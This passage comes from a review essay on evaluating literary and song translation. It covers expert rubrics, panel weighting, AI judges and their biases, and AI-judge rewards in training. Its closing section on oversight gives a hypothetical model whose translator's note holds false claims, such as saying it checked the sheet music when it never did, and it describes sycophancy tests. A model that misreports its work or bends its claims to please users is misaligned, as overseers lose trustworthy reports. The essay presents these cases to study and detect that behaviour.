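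The official translations did worst, mainly because of their style. However, the company translators may have worked from a different brief than the researchers', and the scoring weights penalized style problems heavily.

Comparing the two direct ChatGPT versions is the cleanest test of the specification. The first evaluator saw a clear improvement, but the second saw none. Eighteen English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, also ranked the five versions by appeal without seeing the Japanese. They preferred the version with the specification to the one without, but only slightly. The revised Google version came out best overall, though it had also gone through a second round of work.

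In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They used four kinds of prompt, each written in Chinese, Spanish and English, to produce 48 translations. Two professional translators marked the errors and resolved their disagreements in meetings. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for each error.

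| Prompt | Average score | Major style errors per translation | Mistranslations in 12 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7.84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gives the model the role of an expert translator | 8.35 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Describes where the text was published | 8.30 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Full brief, combining role and context | 8.66 | 0.5 | 3 |

The full brief raised the score by 0.82 points, but assigning a role alone raised it by 0.51, so much of the gain may have had little to do with the stated purpose. The brief halved the number of awkward phrases, from 38 to 19, but made almost no difference to unidiomatic ones (38 and 40). The language of the prompt hardly mattered. The three mistranslations are too few to prove that briefs cause them. Still, a single total would hide the possibility that a brief improves style but reduces accuracy, which is a good reason to count universal errors separately.

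Automatic measures gave the opposite result in both studies. In Lai and Li's study, BLEU, which here counted character sequences shared with a reference translation, ranked the task-only prompt first and the full brief last. In Kayano and Sugawara's, a version of COMET that needs no reference ranked Google Translate first. A developer who relied on these measures would conclude that briefs make translations worse.

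The studies give fair evidence that a brief helps a model, at least with persuasive or journalistic prose. They don't show that a brief helps judges agree, because neither had a comparison group judging without one. Kayano and Sugawara gave the specification to every evaluator. They report a correlation of 0.985 between their two evaluators' scores, but this seems to compare only the averages for the five versions. The same evaluator sometimes marked a phrase as an error in one version and accepted it in another. Lai and Li didn't keep their annotators' separate ratings in a form that allows agreement to be calculated. The closest evidence still comes from medicine, where physicians disagreed more about replies when the conversation lacked context.

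Researchers could test this by asking one group of translators to score a set of verses without a brief and another group to score the same verses with one, then comparing how closely the translators in each group agree.

### Turning experts' reasoning into a standard

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI describes a way to get a rubric's criteria from experts. The company, which sells evaluations of AI systems, has tried the method on AI answers about news and politics.

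1. *Interviews.* Senior practitioners look at real AI answers and explain their judgments. Interviewers ask what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds. They also ask where informed people disagree in good faith.
2. *Standards.* A small internal team turns the recurring patterns into written standards. Each has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. The team revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
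3. *Gold labels.* Other experts, mostly not involved in writing the standards, label a set of answers independently. A senior expert settles each disagreement. If a standard keeps causing disagreements, the team rewrites it.
4. *Calibration.* Engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels about as well as the experts agree with each other. At this stage they may change the judge but not the standards, so they can't redefine a good answer to suit the software.

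The company wants experts to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Two experts labelled each set of test items, with these results:

| What the experts judged | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
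| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

Political lean missed the target alpha of 0.67. Neutrality and state control met it, but their intervals extend well below 0.67, so they could have failed with a different set of items. The alpha for state control is also less certain because the test included few state-controlled sources.

The neutrality standard is an example of criteria that depend on the purpose of the request. A rater first decides what kind of request the user made and then applies the rules for that kind. If a user asks for the case in favour of a policy, a one-sided answer is acceptable and a refusal counts as a failure. If a user asks whether the government should adopt the policy, the answer has to present several sides. Raters who skipped the first step could easily disagree about the same one-sided answer.

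Goldfarb and colleagues also recognise what they call "reasonable pluralism", deep disagreement among experts that isn't caused by the wording of the standard. They refer these cases to a larger group of experts, and if that group can't agree, the majority decides. Suppose eleven translators know that a choir will sing a verse, and six would give up the curls to get a better rhyme while five would not. Giving up the curls then becomes the gold label, and engineers tune the AI judge to repeat that verdict every time. The standard no longer reflects the view of the other five translators, even though they made no mistake. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels can erase meaningful ambiguity, and the company plans to mark ambiguous cases in future.

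Forum AI argues that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". The same objection applies to its own results, since it chose the experts, wrote the standards and ran the tests. In one comparison, its judge agreed closely with the experts about which sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79), while two AI agents that had to write their own rubrics scored 0.03 and 0.30. The agents had a short task description and no labelled examples, so they had little chance of guessing how the company's experts defined a bad source. This supports asking experts for their definitions, but it doesn't show that other experts would have chosen the same ones.

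### Adjudicating to full consensus

A team of classicists and historians of medicine went further and kept talking until everyone agreed. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) studied translations of Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Three AI models each translated twenty passages, half from a theoretical work already available in English and half from a book of drug recipes with no English translation.

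The researchers first narrowed the purpose to conveying Galen's concepts and claims, so they ignored style and kept only two of MQM's error types, terminology and accuracy. At least two experts marked each passage without knowing which model had translated it, then met to resolve every difference in error type and severity. A passage failed if it scored below 87. Under a stricter scheme, a single critical error also failed the passage, because a reader who knows no Greek can't spot the error and work around it.

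| | Average score | Failed on score alone | Failed under the stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work | 95.2 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Drug recipes | 79.9 | 36.7% | 56.7% |

The stricter scheme caught passages that were good on average but contained a dangerous error, such as a wrong ingredient. The carol rubric should treat universal errors the same way, because good lines elsewhere don't make up for a line that tells a congregation the opposite of what Mohr wrote.

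The experts found that even for such a narrow purpose, MQM "does not resolve interpretative plurality". The Greek word *energeia* can mean "activity" or "function" in the same passage, and scholars disagree about which substances some drug names refer to. The consensus scores don't show where these disagreements mattered, because a passage that everyone judged alike from the start looks the same as one they argued over.

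Requiring full consensus makes experts answer each other's reasons, which a majority vote doesn't, but it is slow and some experts may just give in. Forum AI's method overrules the minority, but the company shows readers how far its experts agreed beforehand. An overseer can get most of both benefits with little extra work by saving every expert's original score before the discussion starts. The overseer can then tell whether an expert changed a score to correct a factual mistake or to concede on a matter of taste.

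### Rewriting the criteria that cause trouble

Rubric writers often respond to disagreement by clarifying the wording, and AI judges make this easy. A developer can have several judges apply a rubric, see where they disagree and ask another model to rewrite those parts. To test this method, *Agreement Without Alignment* split the rubrics for three existing datasets into 75 small criteria and had five AI judges from three companies apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of the criteria that had caused the most disagreement and, for comparison, 23 others chosen at random from the rest.

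The clearest effect was on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated. The table shows how much the judges agreed with each other and how closely their combined scores matched the experts' ranking of the summaries (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Match with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
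| Random other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 but did not bring them closer to the experts. Agreement with the experts, measured by tau, fell slightly, though the drop could easily be chance. On the other two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the minimum the researchers had set in advance. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor that rewrote the criteria, so they may have been unusually likely to interpret its wording the same way.

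This is probably because the model rewriting a vague criterion has no information about which meaning the experts intended. Suppose a rubric for the carol includes the criterion "keeps the imagery". A model could rewrite this as "keeps every image in the German", and all five judges would then fail Young's verse. If the singers who wrote the rubric only meant that the verse should still show a sleeping child at night, the judges would be agreeing on a standard the singers never intended. The researchers suggest using disagreement among AI judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide how to clarify them.

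They also found that a model can misgrade a criterion that is worded as a negative. One medical criterion was met only if a reply did *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test reply did ask, but then recorded the criterion as met. Wording the criterion as "The reply answers without asking for more information" would probably have been safer than listing what counts as failing.

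Some kinds of criteria cause more disagreement than others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software for scoring with rubrics. In one test, two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, checked reports by three AI research tools against 931 yes-or-no criteria, producing 2,793 pairs of verdicts.

| Kind of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
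| Sets a quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Calls for critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Calls for a list | 27 | 14.8% |
| Calls for depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

It makes sense that judges would disagree more about the quality of an analysis than about whether a list is present. But the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword, and several groups are tiny. The disagreements are also between two AI judges, so experts might find different criteria difficult. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from one judge being more lenient, which rewording the criteria wouldn't fix.

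Rao and Callison-Burch let a judge answer "cannot assess", and the person running the evaluation decides how that affects the score. This option works well for criteria that apply only for some purposes. For example, a rubric might give three points for keeping the sleepers and five for matching the melody. If the client hasn't said whether anyone will sing the verse, the judge can't tell whether it needs to match the melody. The literal version then scores 3 out of 3 if the software skips that criterion, or 3 out of 8 if it counts the criterion as zero. Skipping is fairer to the translator, but the evaluator should report that nobody checked whether the verse can be sung. Otherwise, a choir director may assume from the perfect score that it can.

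### Combining scores from people who want different things

Even a well-written rubric leaves an overseer with several people's scores. Suppose a panel scores three versions of a verse from 0 to 10, with half the panel judging them for reading and the other half for singing.

| Version | Score for reading | Score for singing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Singable | 3 | 9 | 6 |
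| Compromise | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The compromise has the highest average, although nobody on the panel ranks it first. If a developer trains a model on these averages, the model will learn to write compromises for both.

The winner also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If a share *p* of the panel judges for reading, the averages are

- literal: 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*
- singable: 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 6*p*
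- compromise: 6.5

The literal version wins when *p* is above 7/12, or about 58%, and the singable version wins when *p* is below 5/12, or about 42%. On a panel of ten split five and five, the compromise wins. Replacing one singer with a reader makes the literal version win, and replacing one reader with a singer makes the singable version win, even though the verses are the same. A majority vote on first choices has a similar problem because it picks the larger group's favorite even if the panel splits 51 to 49.

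The compromise is sometimes the right choice. A publisher who can print only one English text for a booklet that people will both read and sing from might want the version whose worst score is highest. The publisher should then compare the versions' worst scores rather than their averages, which give the same answer here only because the panel is evenly split.

When the purposes are known, the simplest solution is to report a score for each one. The literal version gets 9 for reading and 3 for singing, and a choir director can ignore the 9. In training, a developer can reward the model with the singing score when the user asks for something to sing. But each purpose needs its own experts, and someone has to think of the purposes in advance.

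Separate scores don't help when people share a purpose and still disagree. If five of ten choral translators give a verse a 9 and the other five give it a 3 because it leaves out the curls, the overseer can report the distribution and the reasons, but an editor still won't know whether to print the verse.

An editor who needs a single decision can choose a *jury* by deciding openly whose judgments should count for this job. For a carol service, that might be four singers and two literary translators. If the singers rate the versions for singing and the translators rate them for reading, the singable version averages 7, the compromise 6.5 and the literal one 5. For a poetry anthology, the editor could choose two singers and four literary translators instead, and the literal version would win with 7.

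Choosing a jury is another way of choosing weights, so it still involves a value judgment. But it makes that judgment easier to discuss, because most people understand "four singers and two literary translators" better than a weight of 0.67. The editor should choose the jury before seeing any scores, because someone who has seen the scores for these three versions can pick a jury that makes any one of them win.

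## Can AI judges stand in for human experts?

A developer training a translation model may need scores for hundreds of thousands of texts, and only AI judges and other automatic measures are cheap enough to provide them. In literary translation, these are still poor substitutes for people. They have repeatedly scored machine translations above human ones that readers or professional translators preferred. They do much better when an expert has explained what matters in a particular passage.

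### What readers preferred

Ferstler and colleagues built a system for translating novels that used AI judges to review each passage, and they tested the results on people who read for pleasure. They picked 15 novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. All had professional English translations published in 2025 or 2026, so the AI models were less likely to have seen them in training. Two AI agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, produced a rival translation of each novel's opening, about 8,000 words or 30 pages.

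Fifteen people who read between 12 and 120 books a year evaluated two novels each. For each novel, they read one version of the opening from start to finish and rated it, then read and rated the other, without knowing which was human. They then compared the two. After a day's break, they went through both versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor phrases and choosing the version they preferred for each passage. Each novel had two readers, who read the versions in opposite orders.

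| | Preferred the human version | Preferred the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole openings (30 comparisons) | 19 | 11 |
| Short passages (772 comparisons) | 522 | 250 |

The preference over whole openings could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the human share runs from 44% to 80%. The preference over passages is statistically significant, even after accounting for the same people judging many passages from the same books. Readers also highlighted 101 of every 1,000 words as poor in the AI versions, compared with 43 in the human ones.

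The AI translations were often good, though. Readers strongly or moderately wanted to continue after 54% of the AI readings, compared with 66% of the human ones. The results also varied widely by book. Readers chose the AI version in 88% of passages from one novel, *Hooked*, and in only 4% from another, so an average over many books is a poor guide to any particular translation. English may also be an easier language for AI to translate into. In a small follow-up with two books translated into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages.

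The two readers of each novel chose the same version of its opening in only 6 of 15 cases. If they had chosen independently, with the same overall split of 19 to 11, they would have agreed about 54% of the time, or in eight cases. On short passages, readers agreed 64% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. Agreement rose to 80% on passages where both readers thought one version was significantly better. Ferstler and colleagues think that readers share a sense of quality but have different priorities. Two people can dislike the same clumsy sentences, for example, but disagree about how much they spoil thirty pages. With only two readers per book, though, such differences are hard to separate from noise.

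Readers were also bad at telling which translation was the AI's. After reading both versions, they identified it in 17 of 30 cases, when guessing would have given about 15. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases where they preferred the AI version. They may have assumed that the better text must be human, or liked a text more because they thought a person had written it. Either way, an overseer can't measure quality by asking people which text sounds human.

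Every automatic measure favoured the AI translations. LiTransProQA is an AI judge that answers questions about a literary translation, in this case using Gemini 3.1 Pro. COMETKiwi and MetricX are smaller models trained to predict quality from the original and the translation. The last column shows how well each measure matched readers' choices between passages (Kendall's tau). A negative number means the measure tended to favour the version readers liked less.

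| Measure | Human | AI | Match with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |
| COMETKiwi (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
| MetricX, by paragraph (lower is better) | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.22 |
| MetricX, by passage (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 | −0.08 |

The nearly perfect LiTransProQA score is partly circular, because the translation system had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review its own drafts. It revised passages until its reviewers found no major problems or it ran out of attempts. That can't explain the other results, because the system didn't use COMETKiwi or MetricX in its reviews.

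A better defence of the measures is that the readers saw only the English, so they could not tell whether a well-written translation misrepresented the Polish. The measures take the original into account, so their scores may have reflected accuracy correctly even if the readers were right about the reading experience. Testing this requires people who know both languages.

### What professional translators counted as errors

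*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) compared automatic measures with the judgments of professional literary translators. It used excerpts of about 150 words from a poem, a short story and a thriller in English and another three texts in Russian. The English excerpts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch. There were three versions of each translation, one by a professional, one by GPT-4o, and one by GPT-4o with a professional's corrections, making 27 in all.

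The researchers first marked *units of creative potential*, places such as metaphors and idioms where a routine translation may not work. Doctoral students who were also translators then classified how each translation handled them. In one text, a character called Sally "had emerged from her book". The human translator wrote in Catalan that she "had lifted her head", which the students counted as a *creative shift*. GPT-4o wrote that she "had come out", which they counted as a *reproduction*. The professional translators marked errors, giving more points to serious ones, and awarded *kudos* for especially good solutions.

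These judgments combine into a *creativity index*:

creativity index = 100 × (creative shifts / units of creative potential − (error points − kudos) / words in the original)

Take the corrected machine translation of Amy Lowell's poem "A Bath" into Dutch. It had 8 creative shifts, 8 error points and 4 kudos. The poem has 172 words, and the published scores imply that it has 24 units of creative potential. The index is therefore

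100 × (8/24 − (8 − 4)/172) = 100 × (0.333 − 0.023) ≈ 31

The human translation of the poem scored 50 and GPT-4o's scored about −6.

This index has its own weights. In Lowell's poem, one creative shift offsets about seven error points. A literal solution earns no points, even where it is best. John Freeman Young's "all is bright" might earn credit here as a creative shift and lose points under MQM as an addition. The index suits someone who wants to know how inventively a translator solved problems, but not a student who needs a close guide to the original.

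On average, the professionals' judgments put the human translations first and the machine translations last in all three language pairs. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors in the same texts. Adding up the counts for the individual texts gives these totals:

| Errors marked by | Human translations | Corrected machine translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
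| GPT-5.2 | 104 | 110 | 109 |
| Both (the same error) | 14 | 29 | 48 |

The professionals found about three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones. GPT-5.2 found almost the same number in each. The professionals had marked only 14 of the 104 errors that GPT-5.2 marked in the human translations.

Some of these false alarms are mistakes rather than differences in taste. The American "second floor" is the first floor in Europe, so a Dutch translator correctly wrote *eerste verdieping*, "first floor". GPT-5.2 marked this as an error in the human translation but not in the corrected machine version, which used the same words. It also flagged translators' use of the ordinary Dutch and Catalan words for "library" to translate "public library". The machine translations included a word for "public", which the professionals considered a mistake but GPT-5.2 did not flag.

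GPT-5.2 marked errors in 15 of the 38 places where professionals had awarded kudos. One of the 15 was a Dutch rendering of "inwardly assenting" that means "tacitly had to agree". The researchers had told the model to look for objective errors and ignore preferences, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the disagreement.

GPT-5.2 was not much better at recognising creativity. Given the list of units, it agreed with the experts' labels 64% of the time, a kappa of only about 0.24. The experts found 103 creative shifts in the human translations and 35 in the machine ones, while GPT-5.2 found 55 and 54. Its creativity index had a correlation of 0.16 with the experts' index, too weak to distinguish from zero with 27 translations. The nine other automatic measures the researchers tried were also weak guides to creativity. The best had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts' index. None had a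 correlation above 0.2 with the number of creative shifts, and four had negative correlations.

The study has some weaknesses besides its size. In eight of the nine cases, the professional who marked the machine translation had written the human translation of the same text, and may have marked the competing version too harshly. Only one professional marked errors in each translation, so nobody knows how often a second would have marked the same errors. Translators often disagree about individual sentences, as Lommel and colleagues pointed out, so some of the mismatch with GPT-5.2 could be legitimate disagreement, though not where it concerns the floor of a building.

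### What the measures reward

One possible explanation is that automatic measures reward translators for staying close to the grammar of the original. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) looked for signs of this in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels, translated from 16 languages by people, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open model.

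To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a program to tell paragraphs originally written in English from translated ones. They rated a paragraph as more fluent the lower the probability the program gave that it was a translation. To measure faithfulness, they used COMETKiwi, which had also scored the AI versions of the 15 novels above the published translations.

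Paragraphs that read like original English scored slightly worse on COMETKiwi, whereas they should have scored at least slightly better if it measured all-round quality. After the researchers allowed for paragraph length, the correlation between fluency and faithfulness was −0.083, which is very weak. Squaring it shows that the two rankings share less than 1% of their variation. The correlation was −0.078 for human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and slightly positive, at 0.013, for TranslateGemma.

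Such a small number suggests that an overseer can learn almost nothing from a high COMETKiwi score about whether the English is natural. It is poor evidence that translators have to give up faithfulness to gain fluency. "Natural" has a narrow meaning here, since the program learned what original English looks like from novels published between 1800 and 1930. Griebel and Underwood suggest that COMETKiwi may partly give higher scores to wording that mirrors the source. If so, a translator who restructures a sentence so that it reads well in English can lose points even when the meaning is fully preserved.

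Closeness to a source can't be the whole explanation, because AI judges also favour AI writing when there is no source. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people on a Reddit forum and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. An AI judge that didn't know who had written the stories gave the human ones an average of 4.90 for creativity, and gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and value. The test used only one judge, an open model, and others may give lower scores, but a judge that gives nearly every story full marks can't help anyone choose between two of them.

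### The case for AI judges

High scores for machine translation aren't necessarily wrong. According to Gerrits and colleagues, the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation found that the best systems' literary translations were comparable to human ones in several languages. They object that the texts came from a fan-fiction website, which has different conventions from published literature and may include stories by AI or by people writing in a second language. In their own data, which had only nine translations per genre, automatic measures matched the professionals better on thrillers than on poems. Both findings fit the idea that automatic scoring works better on conventional writing.

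Supporters of AI judges also point out that different judges often reach the same verdict. In *Better Literary Translation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B judged six systems that translate literary English into Chinese. On average, two judges agreed on which system was better in 88.9% of the 15 possible pairs. All the disagreements involved Kimi K2, which the Claude models ranked first, Qwen second and DeepSeek fourth.

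That is far better than the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the rankings are unlikely to be random. However, the rankings compare whole systems, based on 2,000 passages each. The judges' scores matched less well on individual passages, with a Kendall's tau between 0.36 and 0.62. More importantly, no people rated the translations. Four judges could agree perfectly that "first floor" was a mistranslation and all be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* also found that clarifying a rubric can bring AI judges closer to each other without bringing them closer to people.

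Stronger models have appeared since most of these studies, and the best evidence for AI judges comes from a study that used some of them. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) examined subtitles for five Soviet comedies whose most famous lines Russian speakers still quote as jokes. The study used 71 of these lines, taken from an online poll of fans. For each line, an expert approved a short explanation of why it is hard to translate and a good English version. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then translated the films under six conditions, ranging from no help to being given the approved translations.

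A human evaluator scored the famous lines without knowing which condition had produced them. The table shows how closely automatic scores matched the evaluator's ranking of the six conditions, averaged over the films. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means they were completely reversed.

| Scored by | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Claude Opus 5.5's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, famous lines only, with the expert's notes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
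| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole film, without notes | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| COMETKiwi, famous lines only | −0.67 | −0.55 |

Sonnet was a useful judge in one set-up and useless in the other. The set-ups differed in both what Sonnet read and the information it had, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. Part of the agreement was also easy to achieve, because one condition gave the translator the same approved answers that the judge had. Without that condition, the figures in the first row fall to 0.67 and 0.52, which is still well above chance.

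Sonnet, the judge, made mistakes even with notes. In one film, a drunk lecturer says that five stars are best, alluding to the grading of Soviet cognac, and Sonnet seldom penalised translations that lost the allusion. In another, the older GPT-5.2 was given the expert's explanation of a sarcastic remark, "Some cook you are!", but sometimes translated the remark as a plain insult such as "You helpless oaf!" Sonnet ranked the translations made with the explanations as the best apart from those that used the approved answers, but the human evaluator ranked them last.

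The human evaluator was also the expert who had approved the notes, so the judge was reproducing one person's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues accept that another expert might have approved different explanations. Reproducing one standard can help an overseer, because an expert who has decided what matters in a text can have a model apply that decision to hundreds of translations. Preparing the notes took each expert less than a day per film. If experts disagree about what matters, the overseer can prepare a set of notes for each view and report both results.

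In *Beyond Reproduction*, Zhang, Eger and colleagues (2026) also applied automatic scoring to specific parts of the text, such as metaphors and wordplay, and combined it with annotations by people trained in translation. Human translations scored 0.246 for creativity. The best of 23 models, Mistral-Large, scored 0.167, and most of the others scored at or near zero. So automatic scoring doesn't have to favour machine translations, at least when people help define what it measures.

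### When an AI judge supplies the training reward

A biased judge does more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several translations of the same text. Each translation's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely.

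Suppose a model translates the American "second floor" into Dutch four times. Three versions wrongly say "second floor", and the judge gives each 5 points. The fourth correctly says "first floor", but the judge mistakes this for an error and gives it 3. The average is 4.5, so each wrong version has an advantage of 0.5 and the correct one has an advantage of −1.5. After enough training on such cases, the model will stop writing the correct version. It will also produce fewer creative solutions if the judge regularly treats them as errors.

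Lin and colleagues trained their own translation models this way, starting with 19,264 literary sentences in English. Qwen3-235B translated each sentence into Chinese, scored the result out of 5 and revised it for up to eight rounds to improve its fluency and literary effect. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to imitate the best versions. They also paired better-scoring versions with worse-scoring ones and trained a reward model to predict which was which. In more than half of the pairs they held back for testing, the two scores differed by less than a quarter of a point, so the reward model was learning some fine distinctions made by a single AI judge.

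The reward for each new translation was

reward = reward model's score + 0.05 × BLEU + format score

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The format score is 0 if the output is in the right format and −5 if it isn't. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the trained models on 2,000 new passages.

| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 65.74 |
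| Then rewarding the reward model's score alone | 64.48 |
| Then rewarding BLEU alone | 65.49 |
| Then rewarding both | 67.25 |

The combined reward raised the score by 1.51 points. A larger model trained the same way reached 69.07, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68.43. Training on the reward model's score alone made the translations worse in Claude's judgment. So a judge from a different company can catch some of the problems that training on an AI judge causes, but only those it doesn't share.

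Suppose an AI judge's score equals a translation's true quality plus 2 points for every step towards a more literal style. If training moves the model one step towards literalness and lowers the translations' true quality by half a point, the score rises by 1.5 points. Scores from every judge with the same bias will rise by the same amount, while scores from a judge that adds only half a point per step will stay the same. Comparing these two kinds of judge would reveal a problem, but if all the available judges add 2 points, their agreement will look like confirmation that the translations improved.

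Nobody knows whether this happened to Lin and colleagues' models, because no people evaluated them. The researchers say that bilingual readers with literary expertise are scarce and expensive. Qwen3-235B scored the training data and was also one of the four judges used to check the results. It ranked their larger model first, ahead of Kimi K2, while both Claude models put Kimi K2 ahead by two to four points. This could mean that training partly fitted the larger model to Qwen's preferences, although DeepSeek also ranked that model first.

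Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LyriCAR*, used an AI judge in training a model to translate English song lyrics into Chinese. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they rewarded four things:

- keeping the markers that separate the lines
- matching the target number of syllables
- rhyming consistently
- conveying the original's meaning and cultural content, which an AI judge scores as −1, 0 or 1

The total reward is a weighted sum of the four. The weights determine how much rhyme counts relative to meaning, much as in the scoring of "Silent Night", but Ren and colleagues don't report them. To save computing time, they used the judge only for translations with middling scores.

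After training, the rhythm score rose from 0.48 to 0.70, the rhyme score from 0.42 to 0.65 and the translation quality score from 0.55 to 0.77. The first two gains are fairly easy to trust as measures of rhythm and rhyme, since a program can count syllables and find rhymes. But all three scores come from the reward that the model was trained to increase. Two outside measures, BLEU and COMET, also improved. The COMET gain is weak evidence of a good song translation, however, because Liu and colleagues found that listeners tended to prefer lyrics with *lower* COMET scores. Ren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to listen to the lyrics or sing them.

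Tutone and colleagues warn that models could end up in a closed loop if developers use AI judges to prepare training data, evaluate the results and train the next generation. Writing would become more uniform, and the judges would keep rating it highly. To break the loop, a developer needs some human verdicts that aren't used in the reward. People could compare translations from before and after training without knowing which is which, and professional translations of the same texts could show whether the judge undervalues human work. Ferstler and colleagues paid about $4,000 for their readers' work on 15 novels, which is too much for every training step but affordable as a final check. Bilingual translators would also have to look for errors that such readers can't see, and song translations should be tested by singing them.

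## How can a model's honesty be tested when its answer cannot be marked right or wrong?

An overseer can test a model's honesty by checking the model's claims about its answer, because most of these are true or false even if the answer itself is neither right nor wrong. For example, translators who disagree about a model's translation of a verse might still check its claims about what the original contains, how many syllables each line has, what the model left out, which purpose it assumed, how confident it is and whether experts disagree.

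### Auditing a translator's note

Suppose a publisher asks a model for "a translation" of the first verse of "Silent Night". The model writes a new verse with the same line lengths and images as John Freeman Young's translation, and adds a note about its choices. An overseer can check each claim in the note separately.

| Claim in the note | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I assumed that a choir will sing this." | Compare it with the request | The publisher gave no purpose, so the model did have to assume one |
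| "Every line has as many syllables as the German." | Count them | False: the first and third lines are each one short |
| "The only image I dropped is the curly hair." | Compare the verse with a list of Mohr's images | False: the sleepers and the lonely watch are missing too |
| "Mohr names Mary and the child as the holy pair." | Read the German | False: Mohr doesn't name the pair |
| "Translators agree that the curls should go." | Look at other translations | False: Bettina Klein restored them in 1998 |
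| "I compared each line with the sheet music." | Read the log of the model's work | False if the model never opened a score |
| "I am 90% sure that a choir can sing it." | Compare many such statements with what choirs can sing | One verse can't settle it |
| "This is the most moving English version." | No check is possible | An opinion, so the overseer leaves it unscored |

The overseer should tell the publisher which claims in this table are false, rather than report only the percentage that are true. A publisher printing a concert programme needs to know about the missing sleepers. A model could also raise its percentage by adding trivial truths, such as the fact that the verse has five lines.

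A note can also mislead by omission. If the model had mentioned only its assumption about the choir, its note would have been accurate, but the publisher wouldn't have learned that three images were missing. The overseer can prevent this by deciding in advance what every note must cover, such as the assumed purpose, anything dropped or added, and any line that doesn't fit the tune.

Testing a model's stated confidence takes many verses. If the model states 90% confidence for each of 100 verses that choirs can sing it, and they can sing only 60, it is overconfident. But its confidence can be right on average without helping the publisher choose between two verses. If choirs can sing 70% of its verses, for example, the model could state 70% every time.

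### Changing the question to test the answer

To test a model for *sycophancy*, the tendency to adjust its claims to please people, an overseer can pose as two clients with opposite tastes. One tells the model that a missing image ruins a translation, and the other says that nobody misses a few curls. Both then show it the same translated verse and ask whether all of Mohr's images are there. Because an image is missing, the model should answer no both times.

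Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran a similar test on a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They asked it true-or-false questions with and without a user's opinion attached, and adding the opinion changed 23% of its answers.

This test can fail in two ways. First, clients' tastes sometimes justify different answers. If the two clients ask for new translations, the model should keep the curls for one and may drop them for the other. The overseer should therefore compare the model's factual claims, not its artistic choices. Second, a model that answers "true" to everything will pass because no opinion changes its answer, so Mytsyk and colleagues also check how many answers are correct.

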